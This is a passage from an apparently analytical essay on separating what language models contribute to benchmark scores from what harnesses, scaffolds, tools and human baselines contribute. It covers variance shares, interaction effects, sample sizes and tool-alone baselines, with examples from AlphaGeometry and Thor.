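The tool component also contained the instruction for submitting a final answer, which the combinations without tools lacked. The GSM8K values suggest that this mattered a great deal. They add up to 0.24, which is the whole score with all five components, so the model must have scored about zero with none. The smaller Qwen3-4B solved 85% of GSM8K problems by plain reasoning in the experiment with a no-op calculator, so this 8-billion-parameter model probably scored zero because it didn't submit its answers in the expected form. Some of the credit for tool use therefore belongs to the answer format, as Liu acknowledges.

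The same data fill in the two-by-two table with real scores. On HotpotQA, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.047 with nothing added and 0.284 with tool use alone, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.101 and 0.369. The Shapley value attributes about 0.25 of the total 0.322 gain to tool use and 0.07 to the larger model. The tool's share would probably shrink under a fairer baseline that included the answer instruction in every run.

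Components interfere when adding one lowers the score. Over ten repetitions on HotpotQA, the small model averaged 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five components. Liu tested ten ways of adding components to tool use, and all ten lowered the average score, six of them by a statistically significant amount before correction for multiple tests. On GSM8K, by contrast, adding structured reasoning and reflection to tool use raised the share of problems solved from 22% to 43%. Adding planning and memory as well lowered it to 24%.

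There is weaker evidence that the same component can help in one combination and hurt in another. When each combination was run once, adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score by 0.068, while adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised the score by 0.094, from 0.160 to 0.254. But the combination that scored 0.254 averaged only 0.170 over ten repetitions. With 32 combinations run once each, some reversals will appear by chance.

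Interference also seems to depend on the model. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the small Llama's score by 0.072 and raised the large one's by the same amount, again in single runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 with tool use alone and 0.398 with all five components. A component's credit for one model is therefore a poor guide to its credit for another.

### Shares of variance

With several models and several harnesses there is no single gain to divide. Researchers instead ask how much of the variation among the scores comes from each factor. *MedicalHarness* tested five open-weight models with five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, repeating everything three times, for 8,025 attempts. It writes the average score of model *m* with harness *h* in repetition σ as

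*y*<sub>*mh*σ</sub> = μ + α<sub>*m*</sub> + β<sub>*h*</sub> + γ<sub>*mh*</sub> + ε<sub>*mh*σ</sub>.

Here μ is the overall average, α is the difference between the model's average and μ, and β is the same for the harness. The interaction γ is what remains of the pair's average after subtracting those three, and ε is the difference between one repetition and the pair's average. Because every model ran with every harness equally often, the squares of α, β, γ and ε, summed over all runs, add up exactly to the total variation, so each has a definite share of it.

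The model accounted for 58% of the variance on average across four kinds of task. The harness contributed 12%, the interaction between the two another 12%, and variation between repeated runs the remaining 18%. The shares differed greatly by task. For finding facts in long patient histories, the harness alone accounted for 25%. For multi-step work with clinical data, where success was rare, run-to-run variation accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model.

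A harness can also affect whether the model gives an answer. For clinical calculations and patient histories, the study compared scores only on questions the model had answered with every harness. In eight of ten comparisons, those scores differed by 2 to 6 points between harnesses, while the share of attempts that produced an answer differed by up to 54 points. An experimenter who doesn't separate scores from answer rates could mistake missing answers for weak reasoning.

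A share of variance also depends on which models and harnesses the experimenter chose. Suppose one harness adds 2 points to every model's score and another subtracts 2. If the two models average 30% and 70%, the variance from the models is 20² = 400 and the variance from the harnesses is 2² = 4, so the models account for 99% of the total. If the models instead average 49% and 51%, their variance is 1 and their share falls to 1 ÷ 5 = 20%, even though switching the harness still changes every score by 4 points.

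This happens with real data too. In the patient-history test, *MedicalHarness* found that changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model when all five models were included, but 1.45 times as much with only the three models in its main results. Leaving out two models made the same five harnesses matter more than the model instead of less.

### Large swings and small shares

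Ríos-García and colleagues estimated that scaffolds account for 1.5% of the explained variance in their scientific tasks. Their models ranged from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The two scaffolds were much more alike, since both gave the models the same tools. Comparing very different models on similar scaffolds will produce a small scaffold share, as in the example with 30% and 70%.

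Their larger figure, 41.4%, is the share for reasoning ability, which they estimated from separate test questions in each domain. This is also narrower than "the base model", the term their abstract uses. They attributed another 30.1% to the domain and the breadth of the task. All these percentages exclude variance that their statistical model couldn't explain.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports apparently opposite results. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace preregistered the study, publishing his predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data. He tested each of five models with each of three scaffolds, allowing three attempts at each question. ReAct alternates reasoning with tool calls. Planner-Actor-Rater has the model plan, act and judge the answer in three separate roles. Planner-then-executor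 has the model write a complete plan before it can use any tools. The results below are for the 86 questions of medium difficulty.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
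| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Changing the scaffold moved Opus's score by 28 points in the headline result but by only 14 in the table. The figures differ because a software error at Anthropic ended 43 of Opus's 258 attempts with Planner-Actor-Rater and none with ReAct. The table counts those attempts as wrong, while the 28-point figure excludes them. Excluding them assumes that Opus would have succeeded in them as often as in the others. But the error occurred when the software had removed earlier web addresses from a long history, so the interrupted attempts may have been on harder questions. If so, the true gap is probably less than 28 points.

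The gap also includes an effect of the tools, because ReAct came with a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor. Only the last two columns hold the tools fixed. In those columns, switching to planner-then-executor lowered Haiku's score by 20 points and raised Gemini's by 11, an interaction of 31 points that a difference in tools can't explain. The software error doesn't explain Haiku's loss either, since the loss grows to 26 points when the affected attempts are excluded.

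Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The scaffold's effect differed between models by more than chance would explain, but not in the predicted direction. On the medium questions, GPT-5.5 varied least of the models in the table, and Opus varied more than Sonnet.

In a variance calculation on the same 15 scores, the models account for 89% of the variance, the scaffolds for 4% and the interaction (including chance variation) for 7%. The scaffolds' share is very small even though there are swings of 14 points and an interaction of 31 points. The models' averages range from 32% to 79%, with Haiku far below the rest. Without Haiku, the models' share falls to 75% and the scaffolds' rises to 18%. Scaffolds could therefore seem important in a summary that reported only the largest swing and unimportant in one that reported only their smallest share.

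The largest swing also tends to grow with the number of comparisons, because it comes from the most extreme case. Zhang and colleagues cite differences of nearly 48 points for a single model on a public leaderboard. They also cite a more ordinary case, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of software problems with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. The larger difference can occur when a model and scaffold are badly matched, but it is weak evidence of the usual effect.

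### Two analyses of one leaderboard

Researchers can disagree even when they start from the same data. Two groups analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a collection of nine benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues assembled. The leaderboard is far from a full factorial design, with only two or three scaffolds per benchmark and many combinations missing.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues concluded that scaffolds explain more of the variation in price-performance than models do. They first predicted accuracy, on a log-odds scale, from the cost of the run and the benchmark. Adding the scaffold's identity as a predictor improved the fit more than adding the model's identity did. In some cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy as a general one at about a hundredth of the cost.

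The regression by Gundlach and colleagues favours scaffolds over models in two ways. First, it accounts for cost before the models, which may remove part of the models' contribution because better models usually cost more. Second, most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so their estimated effects can be specific to that benchmark, while each model is assigned the same effect on every benchmark it is tested on. Gundlach and colleagues recognise that scaffolds and benchmarks overlap, and they add the benchmarks before the scaffolds to reduce this. That accounts for differences in benchmark difficulty, but the regression can still fit scaffolds more flexibly than models.

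Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated the effects of models, scaffolds, tasks and their interactions together, without adjusting for cost. They found about even odds that models vary more than scaffolds overall, but an 84% probability that scaffolds differ more than models in which tasks they help to solve. Two scaffolds with the same average score may therefore solve different tasks, as happened with Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench.

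They also asked how reliably a leaderboard ranks models. If σ²<sub>*M*</sub> is the variance of the lasting differences between models and σ²<sub>*MA*</sub> that of the interaction between model and scaffold, the reliability with *a* scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks is

σ²<sub>*M*</sub> ÷ (σ²<sub>*M*</sub> + σ²<sub>*MA*</sub> / *a*).

The formula no longer includes the number of tasks. If the two variances are equal, the reliability of a leaderboard with two scaffolds can't exceed 0.67 however many tasks are added, but four scaffolds raise the limit to 0.80. On the real leaderboard, unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability for any benchmark by at most 0.10. For Online Mind2Web, the benchmark of tasks on real websites, it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153.

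When Hardy and colleagues instead ranked complete pairs of model and scaffold, the reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. A leaderboard can therefore help a buyer choose a combination even if it is a poor guide to which model is better. The estimates for models are uncertain because two or three scaffolds give little information about how much scaffolds differ, but having so few scaffolds is also why the reliability of the model rankings is low.

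### Lewontin's objection

In *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued against reading shares of variance as shares of causation. He was responding to attempts to say how much of a human trait is due to genes and how much to environment. His argument applies to models and harnesses with little change.

Part of the objection is that a share describes one population in one set of environments. In the example with 2-point harness effects, the models' share fell from 99% to 20% without any change in how the harnesses worked. Better harnesses could still help even when the harness share is small, because the sample may not include any harness that is much better or worse than the others.

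Lewontin pointed out that if two people each lay bricks, we can count how many each one laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't sensibly say how much of the wall each built. A model that can't submit an answer without its harness is like the second case. An analysis of variance still produces numbers, but when model and harness interact, the average effect of a harness may not describe its effect on any actual model. In Starace's results, planner-then-executor averages 2 points below Planner-Actor-Rater, though it raised two models' scores and lowered the other three's.

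Lewontin recommended studying the norm of reaction, which is how each genotype turns out in each environment. Its equivalent here is the full table of scores for every model with every harness.

The best reply is that a share can still answer a narrower but useful question, which is why the systems now on sale differ rather than why any system works at all. If the sample represents those systems, a harness share of 4% means that giving them all an average harness would remove little of the variation between them. A factorial experiment also supports causal claims better than the genetic studies Lewontin criticised. Human genes and environments are often correlated, but an experimenter can run every model with every harness, which ensures that the average effects are causal.

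This reply works for people choosing among models and harnesses like those in the sample, but it doesn't support a general claim that the model or the harness matters more. In the additive example, the 4-point difference between the harnesses is the useful result because it holds for both pairs of models, while the share holds for only one. Researchers should therefore report effects in points, give the full table when the interaction is large, and list the models and harnesses beside any share.

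### How many tasks an interaction needs

An interaction combines four scores, and the chance error in each one adds to the total. With 400 independent tasks in each cell and scores near 50%, the 95% margins are:

- One score: 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 400) = 4.9 points
- A difference between two scores: 4.9 × √2 = 6.9 points
- An interaction: 4.9 × √4 = 9.8 points

Such an experiment would easily detect the invented interaction of −20 points, but it would usually miss a true interaction of 5 points. With 400 tasks per cell, the true interaction has to be about 14 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Reducing the interaction's margin of error to 4.9 points takes 1,600 tasks per cell.

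The design measures average effects more precisely. The tool effect averaged over both models uses all four cells, so its margin of error is 4.9 points, compared with 6.9 points for the effect on either model alone. A full factorial with 400 tasks per cell can therefore measure a tool's average contribution quite well but still leave its interaction with the model uncertain.

Small crossed experiments can mislead. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested each combination of three models and four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks, and reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 26.7 points, or four tasks. Even if no other results changed, all four would move in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The paper also reports that one scaffold tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The published score ranges imply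 that this gap grew from one task to three.

Running the same tasks in every cell reduces these margins, as it does when comparing one model with and without a tool. If task results have the same correlation *r* between every pair of cells, the margins for a difference and an interaction are both multiplied by √(1 − *r*). At a correlation of 0.5, the margin for a difference falls from 6.9 to 4.9 points, and the margin for an interaction falls from 9.8 to 6.9. The only extra work is publishing results task by task so that others can repeat the calculation.

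Repeated runs reduce only the part of the error that comes from the model's varying output. Suppose the model solves half the tasks 30% of the time and the other half 70% of the time. The variance of a single result is 0.25, of which 0.21 is variation between attempts and 0.04 is variation between tasks. Averaging five attempts at each of 400 tasks reduces the variance per task to 0.21 ÷ 5 + 0.04 = 0.082, and the margin of error for one score falls from 4.9 to 2.8 points. More attempts can't bring it below 2.0 if the experimenter wants to generalize to new tasks. If the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, repeating them doesn't help.

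The repetitions also aren't independent tasks, and treating them as such makes the margins of error too small. Starace avoided this by resampling whole questions, keeping each question's three attempts together. On the 53 easier questions, Haiku scored 45.9% with ReAct, and the margin was about 10 points. Treating the 159 attempts as independent would have given 8 points, and a single attempt at each question about 13, so the repetitions narrowed the margin somewhat. Opus scored 83.0%, and its margin of about 9 points was close to the 10 that a single attempt at each question would have given. Its results evidently changed little between attempts, so a more precise score would have required more questions.

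## The tool without the language model

Every run in a factorial experiment includes a language model, so the experiment can't show whether the tool needed one. A tool-alone baseline supplies the missing run, with a fixed rule, a random policy or a simple program choosing what to give the tool. If *A* is the score, the model's contribution on top of the tool is

*A*(model and tool) − *A*(tool alone).

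Suppose a model proves no theorems unaided and 80% of them with a proof-search program. The tool effect is 80 points, but that doesn't show how much the model contributes when it uses the program. To measure that, the program can be run with a random policy supplying its inputs. If it then proves 20% of the theorems, the model adds 60 points, but if it proves 75%, the model adds only 5. Most evaluations of models with tools leave out this run, partly because many tools can't do anything alone.

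### When a tool can run alone

Running a tool alone requires a problem in a form the tool accepts, a set of inputs that a program can list or draw at random, and an automatic test of success. Theorem provers, optimization solvers and search procedures with automatic scoring meet these conditions. A program can feed them thousands of inputs and keep one that works.

A calculator can't turn a word problem into an expression. A simple program could solve a few easy problems by adding up all the numbers in the text. A program that tried every possible expression would have no way to identify the correct result. The tool-alone score is therefore close to zero, which shows that something has to read the problem, but not that the task needs a capable model.

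A search engine falls in between. It can find some evidence with the whole question as its query, as it did on BrowseComp-Plus, but it can't write an answer.

### AlphaGeometry and its engine

Olympiad geometry meets the conditions well. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, which joins a small language model to a symbolic engine. The engine applies rules of the form "if X, then Y" to the facts in the problem, and solves linear equations relating angles, ratios and distances. It continues until it proves the theorem or can deduce nothing new.

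Many proofs also need a point that the problem doesn't mention, such as the midpoint of a side. When the engine can't finish a proof, AlphaGeometry's language model proposes such a point and the engine runs again with the extra facts. Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry and competing systems on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), translated into a formal language.

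| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, an older algebraic technique | 10 |
| Engine with geometric rules only | 7 |
| Full engine (rules and algebra) | 14 |
| Full engine, points proposed by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine, points from hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine alone solves 14 problems, more than half of AlphaGeometry's 25. With the language model, the system solves 11 more problems than the engine alone, but only 7 more than the engine with hand-written heuristics. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaGeometry*, compared the system with Wu's method, the previous best, which gives a lead of 15. Part of that lead comes from the engine, whose algebra was also new and doubled its score from 7 to 14.

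The size of the model's contribution also depends on the model. GPT-4 added one problem to the same engine, while the specialized model added 11 with just 151 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The specialized model was trained on 100 million synthetic proofs that the engine had generated. When it was trained only on the examples that involve auxiliary points, the system solved 21 problems. Some of what the model contributes at test time therefore came from the tool during training.

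### Stronger baselines for the same test

Three months later, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) retested Wu's method in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*. The method turns a problem into polynomial equations in the points' coordinates and checks whether the conclusion follows from them. A different implementation solved 15 of the 30 problems instead of 10, even though four couldn't be expressed in the software. It solved 14 of the 15 in under five seconds each.

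Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21 problems on a laptop, with a limit of five minutes per problem. Wu's method solves 15 alone and the engine solves 14, so they must overlap on only eight. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that the full AlphaGeometry system had failed, bringing their combined total to 27.

In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) replaced the language model with two simple programs. One adds auxiliary points at random. The other, HAGeo, calculates coordinates for the whole diagram and looks for points with a notable property, such as a point where three lines meet or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It picks one at random, repeats this for up to six rounds, and runs the engine on the result. If that fails, it starts again with new points, up to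 4,096 times. Adding random points solved 25 of the 30 problems, and HAGeo solved 28.

| Baseline without a language model | Problems solved | AlphaGeometry's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, as first reported | 10 | +15 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine | 14 | +11 |
| Engine with the older heuristics | 18 | +7 |
| Engine and Wu's method | 21 | +4 |
| Random points, faster engine | 25 | 0 |
| HAGeo | 28 | −3 |

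The last column uses AlphaGeometry's published score of 25. Duan and colleagues count 24, because one published proof assumes without justification that three points lie on a line.

Later baselines erased AlphaGeometry's lead, but the system itself didn't change, and it still solves 11 fewer problems without its language model. The baselines refute a different claim, that reaching 25 on this test requires a language model. A negative lead means only that another method does better, not that the model harms AlphaGeometry.

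Random points may work so well partly because many problems have more than one useful construction. *Euclid-Omni* (2026), a later geometry system, often found different auxiliary points than AlphaGeometry did for the same problems, and sometimes needed fewer.

### The effect of a faster engine

The random baseline doesn't isolate the model's contribution, because Duan and colleagues also rewrote the engine. Their engine averages 1.75 seconds on the 30 problems, compared with 42.77 for the original, and can handle cases where two points defined in different ways are the same point. Arranging the results by engine shows which runs are missing.

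| Source of auxiliary points | Original engine | Faster engine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 15 |
| Random | not reported | 25 |
| Heuristics (different rules in each column) | 18 | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry's model | 25 | not reported |

The faster engine solves only one more problem without extra points, but its speed allows many more attempts with them. Random points might do much worse with the original engine, and the language model might solve more than 25 problems with the faster one. Running both experiments would show how much of the baseline's success comes from speed.

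Thirty problems are also too few to rank systems whose scores differ by only one or two problems. Duan and colleagues therefore assembled 409 olympiad problems with difficulty ratings from 1 to 7. The random policy and HAGeo had 2,048 attempts at each problem.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
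| 4 to 7 | 136 | 15 | 15 | 35 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

Adding random points solved 27 more problems than AlphaGeometry, all of them rated below 4 for difficulty. On harder problems the two methods tied. But AlphaGeometry ran with a much narrower search than in the original study, keeping 16 partial solutions at each step instead of 512, so that it would finish in the time allowed on one 64-core machine. Trinh and colleagues had found that cutting this number to eight reduced its score on the 30 problems from 25 to 21. The comparison is fair for someone with that machine, but it probably understates what the model can do with more computation.

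Duan and colleagues report that a newer system, AlphaGeometry2, solves all 30 problems in this test. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that it solves 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, while its predecessor solves 54%. This larger set includes the problems that the predecessor couldn't represent.

The model-alone result has changed even more. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO by writing proofs in ordinary language, each earning full marks on five problems. GPT-4's score of zero is representative only of models from its time. An engine that once supplied more than half of a system's score may add little to a current model, and measuring how much it adds would require new runs.

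### Equal compute

A random policy with an automatic checker will eventually find any solution it has some chance of finding. Its score therefore means little without a budget. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>.

Suppose a model's proposals are 20 times as likely to work as random ones, and each method gets 2,048 attempts. If a random attempt succeeds once in 1,000, random proposals have an 87% chance of solving the problem and the model has a nearly 100% chance. If a random attempt succeeds once in 100,000, the chances are 2% and 34%. The model's advantage per attempt is the same in both cases, but its lead is 13 percentage points in the first and 32 in the second. With unlimited attempts, it would have no lead, and its only contribution would be to save time.

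Giving the random policy 8,192 attempts instead of 2,048 raised the number of problems it solved from 204 to 218 out of 409. HAGeo solved 263 with the same engine and only 2,048 attempts, so choosing better points helped far more than quadrupling the attempts.

Experimenters also have to decide whether to give the baseline the same amount of computation as the full system or the same number of attempts. Trinh and colleagues matched computation by giving the heuristic baseline 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half. This method favors a baseline whose attempts are quick, but matching the number of attempts ignores the computation needed to run the model. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and improves programs, every program gets a fixed time limit for evaluation. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) points out that the evaluators'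 total computing time is therefore proportional to the number of calls to the model. A baseline with the same number of evaluations but no model would use less computation, and the experimenter could use the difference to run more evaluations.

None of these budgets includes training. Generating AlphaGeometry's training examples took 72 hours on 100,000 processors. That computation matters little if the model solves many thousands of problems, but a great deal if it solves only 30.

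### Thor and Sledgehammer

AlphaGeometry's model only proposes points, so it has no natural score without the engine. Thor, an earlier system for proving theorems (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022), allows a fuller comparison because both of its parts can produce proofs alone. It was built for Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. Isabelle users can call Sledgehammer, which passes the current goal and hundreds of possibly relevant library facts to automatic provers and rebuilds any proof they find.

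Selecting facts is hard for a language model that can't read the whole library. Only 1.9% of the model's steps that cited facts advanced the proof, compared with 28.2% of its other steps. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained the model to output a special symbol wherever Sledgehammer could finish the goal, and the harness then called Sledgehammer.

| | PISA (3,000 theorems) | MiniF2F (244 competition problems) |
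|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer alone | 25.7% | 10.4% |
| Language model alone | 39.0% | 24.2% |
| Solved by at least one of the two | 48.8% | 27.5% |
| Thor | 57.0% | 29.9% |

On PISA, a set of theorems from Isabelle's libraries, adding Sledgehammer raises the model's score by 18.0 percentage points. Running the two separately and accepting either proof would have given 9.8 of those points. The other 8.2 require the two to work together on one proof. Jiang and colleagues describe 8.2% as the share of theorems that only Thor, the combined system, solved. That figure is a minimum, because the share is higher if Thor failed on any theorem that one of the parts proved alone.

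Extra time doesn't explain the gain, because Thor had up to 500 seconds per theorem, while the separate runs had a total of 620 (500 for the model and 120 for Sledgehammer). On MiniF2F the corresponding gain is only 2.4 points, or six problems, which is weak evidence that the model and Sledgehammer solve more together than separately on that kind of task.

The successful proofs suggest a stronger tool-alone baseline. In one, the model replaced a term with its definition, called a standard simplification command, and left the rest to Sledgehammer. In another, it began with induction on a tree, simplified, and again called Sledgehammer. A program could try a fixed list of such openings on every theorem and call Sledgehammer after each. This would serve the same purpose as random points in geometry, and any theorems the program proved would reduce the 8.2 points that now seem to need the model.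 The model-alone score would probably rise too if a current model replaced Thor's, which had 700 million parameters.

### Simple baselines for program search

In AlphaEvolve and similar systems, a language model writes a program, an evaluator runs and scores it, and the system puts some of the better programs into the next prompt. At least three parts of such a system could contribute to its success: the model, the evaluator and the procedure that decides which programs to keep.

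*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) replaces only the procedure. It compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of this type, with two simpler methods, random sampling and sequential sampling, on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. All three used the same evaluators and prompts, models from the Gemini 2.5 family, and a budget of $20 per problem. Random sampling asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without error, whatever their scores.

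Random sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems and tied it on two, while sequential sampling beat it on four and tied it on two. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so these results don't establish that the simpler methods are better, but they give little reason to credit its performance to its more elaborate procedure. The model wrote the programs in every condition, so the experiment doesn't measure the model's contribution.

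Expert hints in the prompt and a new formulation of the problem, both supplied by people, mattered more. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing circles into a square contains such hints, and with it the system reached its published result in all three runs. With a minimal prompt, it did so in one of three. For the uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, every method improved the earlier bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem to cover a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482.

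A test without the language model comes from Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*. They gave some of AlphaEvolve's problems to two general-purpose optimization solvers. One task is to place *n* circles in a unit square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. If circle *i* has centre (*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *y*<sub>*i*</sub>) and radius *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, the solver maximizes Σ*r*<sub>*i*</sub> subject to

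*r*<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *x*<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ 1 − *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, *r*<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *y*<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ 1 − *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, and

(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*<sub>*j*</sub>)² + (*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *y*<sub>*j*</sub>)² ≥ (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> + *r*<sub>*j*</sub>)² for every pair.

The first two conditions keep each circle inside the square, and the third prevents overlaps. The researchers also limited the circles' total area to help the solvers. For 32 circles, the best sum of radii was 2.93957, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.93794, and the packing passed AlphaEvolve's published checking code. A typical run took about four hours on one processor core.

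The improvement is only 0.06%, but the solver achieved it without a language model. Berthold and colleagues also note that in a replication of AlphaEvolve's circle packing, the language model ended up writing a program that called a standard numerical optimizer. Part of such a program's score is due to the optimizer, and a comparison between language models would not show this.

The solvers' lead may not last. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) has the language model write programs around basin-hopping, a classical method that repeatedly jumps to a new starting point and improves it. The paper reports matching or beating the solvers' results, though with light manual adjustment.

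### Human knowledge in the rules

One could object that HAGeo isn't a tool running alone, because its rules contain human knowledge of geometry, such as the usefulness of a point where three lines meet. Its score therefore shows that human knowledge can replace the model's knowledge, not that the problems can be solved without either.

The objection is weaker against random points, which scored 25 without those rules. But people also chose the constructions the random policy draws from, including midpoints, reflections and perpendiculars. AlphaGeometry depends on human knowledge too, because people wrote its engine's deduction rules and the list of constructions used to generate its training data. Since the baselines and the full system both use human knowledge, comparing them shows only what learning adds to it.

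A rule can still give a baseline an unfair advantage if the researchers wrote it with the test problems in mind. The best protection is to finalize the rules first and then test them on problems that other people chose. Duan and colleagues used a much larger second test, but they assembled it themselves.

Trinh and colleagues also argue for the learned model on the grounds that their method could carry over to other fields. The method needs definitions of the objects, a way to generate random premises, an engine, and a procedure for tracing each conclusion back to the facts it used. Heuristics for geometry would be useless in number theory, so someone would have to write new ones. This is a good reason to value the training method, but their results cover only geometry, and building an engine for a new field also takes expert work.

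A tool-alone score also leaves out the work people do to put a problem into a form the tool can use. Someone had to translate the 409 geometry problems from ordinary language before any engine could start on them. Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o for a first attempt, but fewer than 20% of the translations passed a numerical check without correction, and people revised the rest. Berthold and colleagues likewise wrote the equations for their solvers. The circle problem needed only textbook definitions, but packing circles into an ellipse required a new formulation that they regard as their main contribution to modelling.

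## People with the same tools

Instead of a simple program, experimenters can put people in the model's place. Some give people and a model the same tools and compare their scores. Others give everyone the tools and choose at random who also gets a model. If *A* is the score, the two designs measure different things:

- Operator comparison: *A*(model with tools) − *A*(people with tools)
- Access trial: *A*(people with tools and model) − *A*(people with tools)

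Suppose people with a search engine answer 80% of questions correctly, a model with the same search engine answers 70%, and people with both answer 85%. The model scores 10 points lower than people with the same search engine, yet giving it to people raises their score by 5 points. Neither figure measures how much the model adds to the search engine, which depends on how many questions a simple rule could answer from the search results. The people's scores would be the same whether the rule could answer 65% of the questions, in which case the model adds 5 points, or only 10%, in which case it adds 60.

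### Three human baselines

In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) tested people and GPT-4 on the general-assistant questions that Starace later used to compare scaffolds. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA as a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions that experts wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times professionals on software tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses these times to express a model's ability in hours of human work. The three human baselines differ in almost every condition that could affect them.

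| | GAIA | GPQA | METR's timed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Paid annotators, not experts | Skilled non-experts, and experts with or pursuing a PhD | Professionals with about 5 years' experience |
| Time | About 6 to 17 minutes per question | Over 30 minutes on average for non-experts | As quickly as possible |
| Tools | The web and any attached files | Unrestricted web access for non-experts | Generally the same as the agent's |
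| Result | 92% correct | 34% for non-experts, 65% for experts | Average time of successful attempts |

On GAIA, GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools in ChatGPT) scored 15%, 77 points below people. But the tools were not really the same. The researchers chose GPT-4's tools for each question, either a mode that could run code and read files or up to three plugins. They therefore did part of the model's work, and it could not switch tools if they chose poorly. The selection of questions also favoured people. Two new annotators answered each question, and when they disagreed with its writer, the researchers corrected or removed it. They had no such rule for questions that confused GPT-4.

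Newer models have closed most of the gap. Kapoor and colleagues measured 64.8% for Claude Opus 4 on the 165 public questions, and Starace measured 86.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the questions of medium difficulty. The gap also depends on the scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% with one scaffold and 37.0% with another, which puts it 28 or 55 points behind the annotators. A model with a browser may also find the published answers, which the annotators could not do in 2023.

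GPQA's non-experts scored 34%, 9 points above the 25% that guessing would give, which shows how little a capable outsider gains from half an hour of searching. A model that scores far above 34% with a search engine must be contributing something more, either knowledge of the subject or much better searching. The experts scored 65%, or 74% after an adjustment for mistakes they identified in retrospect. A model that scores 50% therefore does better than the non-experts but worse than the experts.

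Many developers report only GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Its compilers kept a question only if both experts answered it correctly and most non-experts got it wrong. The original experts would therefore score 100% on Diamond and the non-experts less than 50%, whatever their true abilities, so a fair human baseline needs new people. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the test came out, and later models have done much better. These scores are not comparable with the human scores of 34% and 65%, which come from the full set of questions.

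### Hours of human work

METR's result is a length of time. Its staff run each agent six times on every task and fit a curve that relates success to the time people need. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* is

1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>),

where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 50 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

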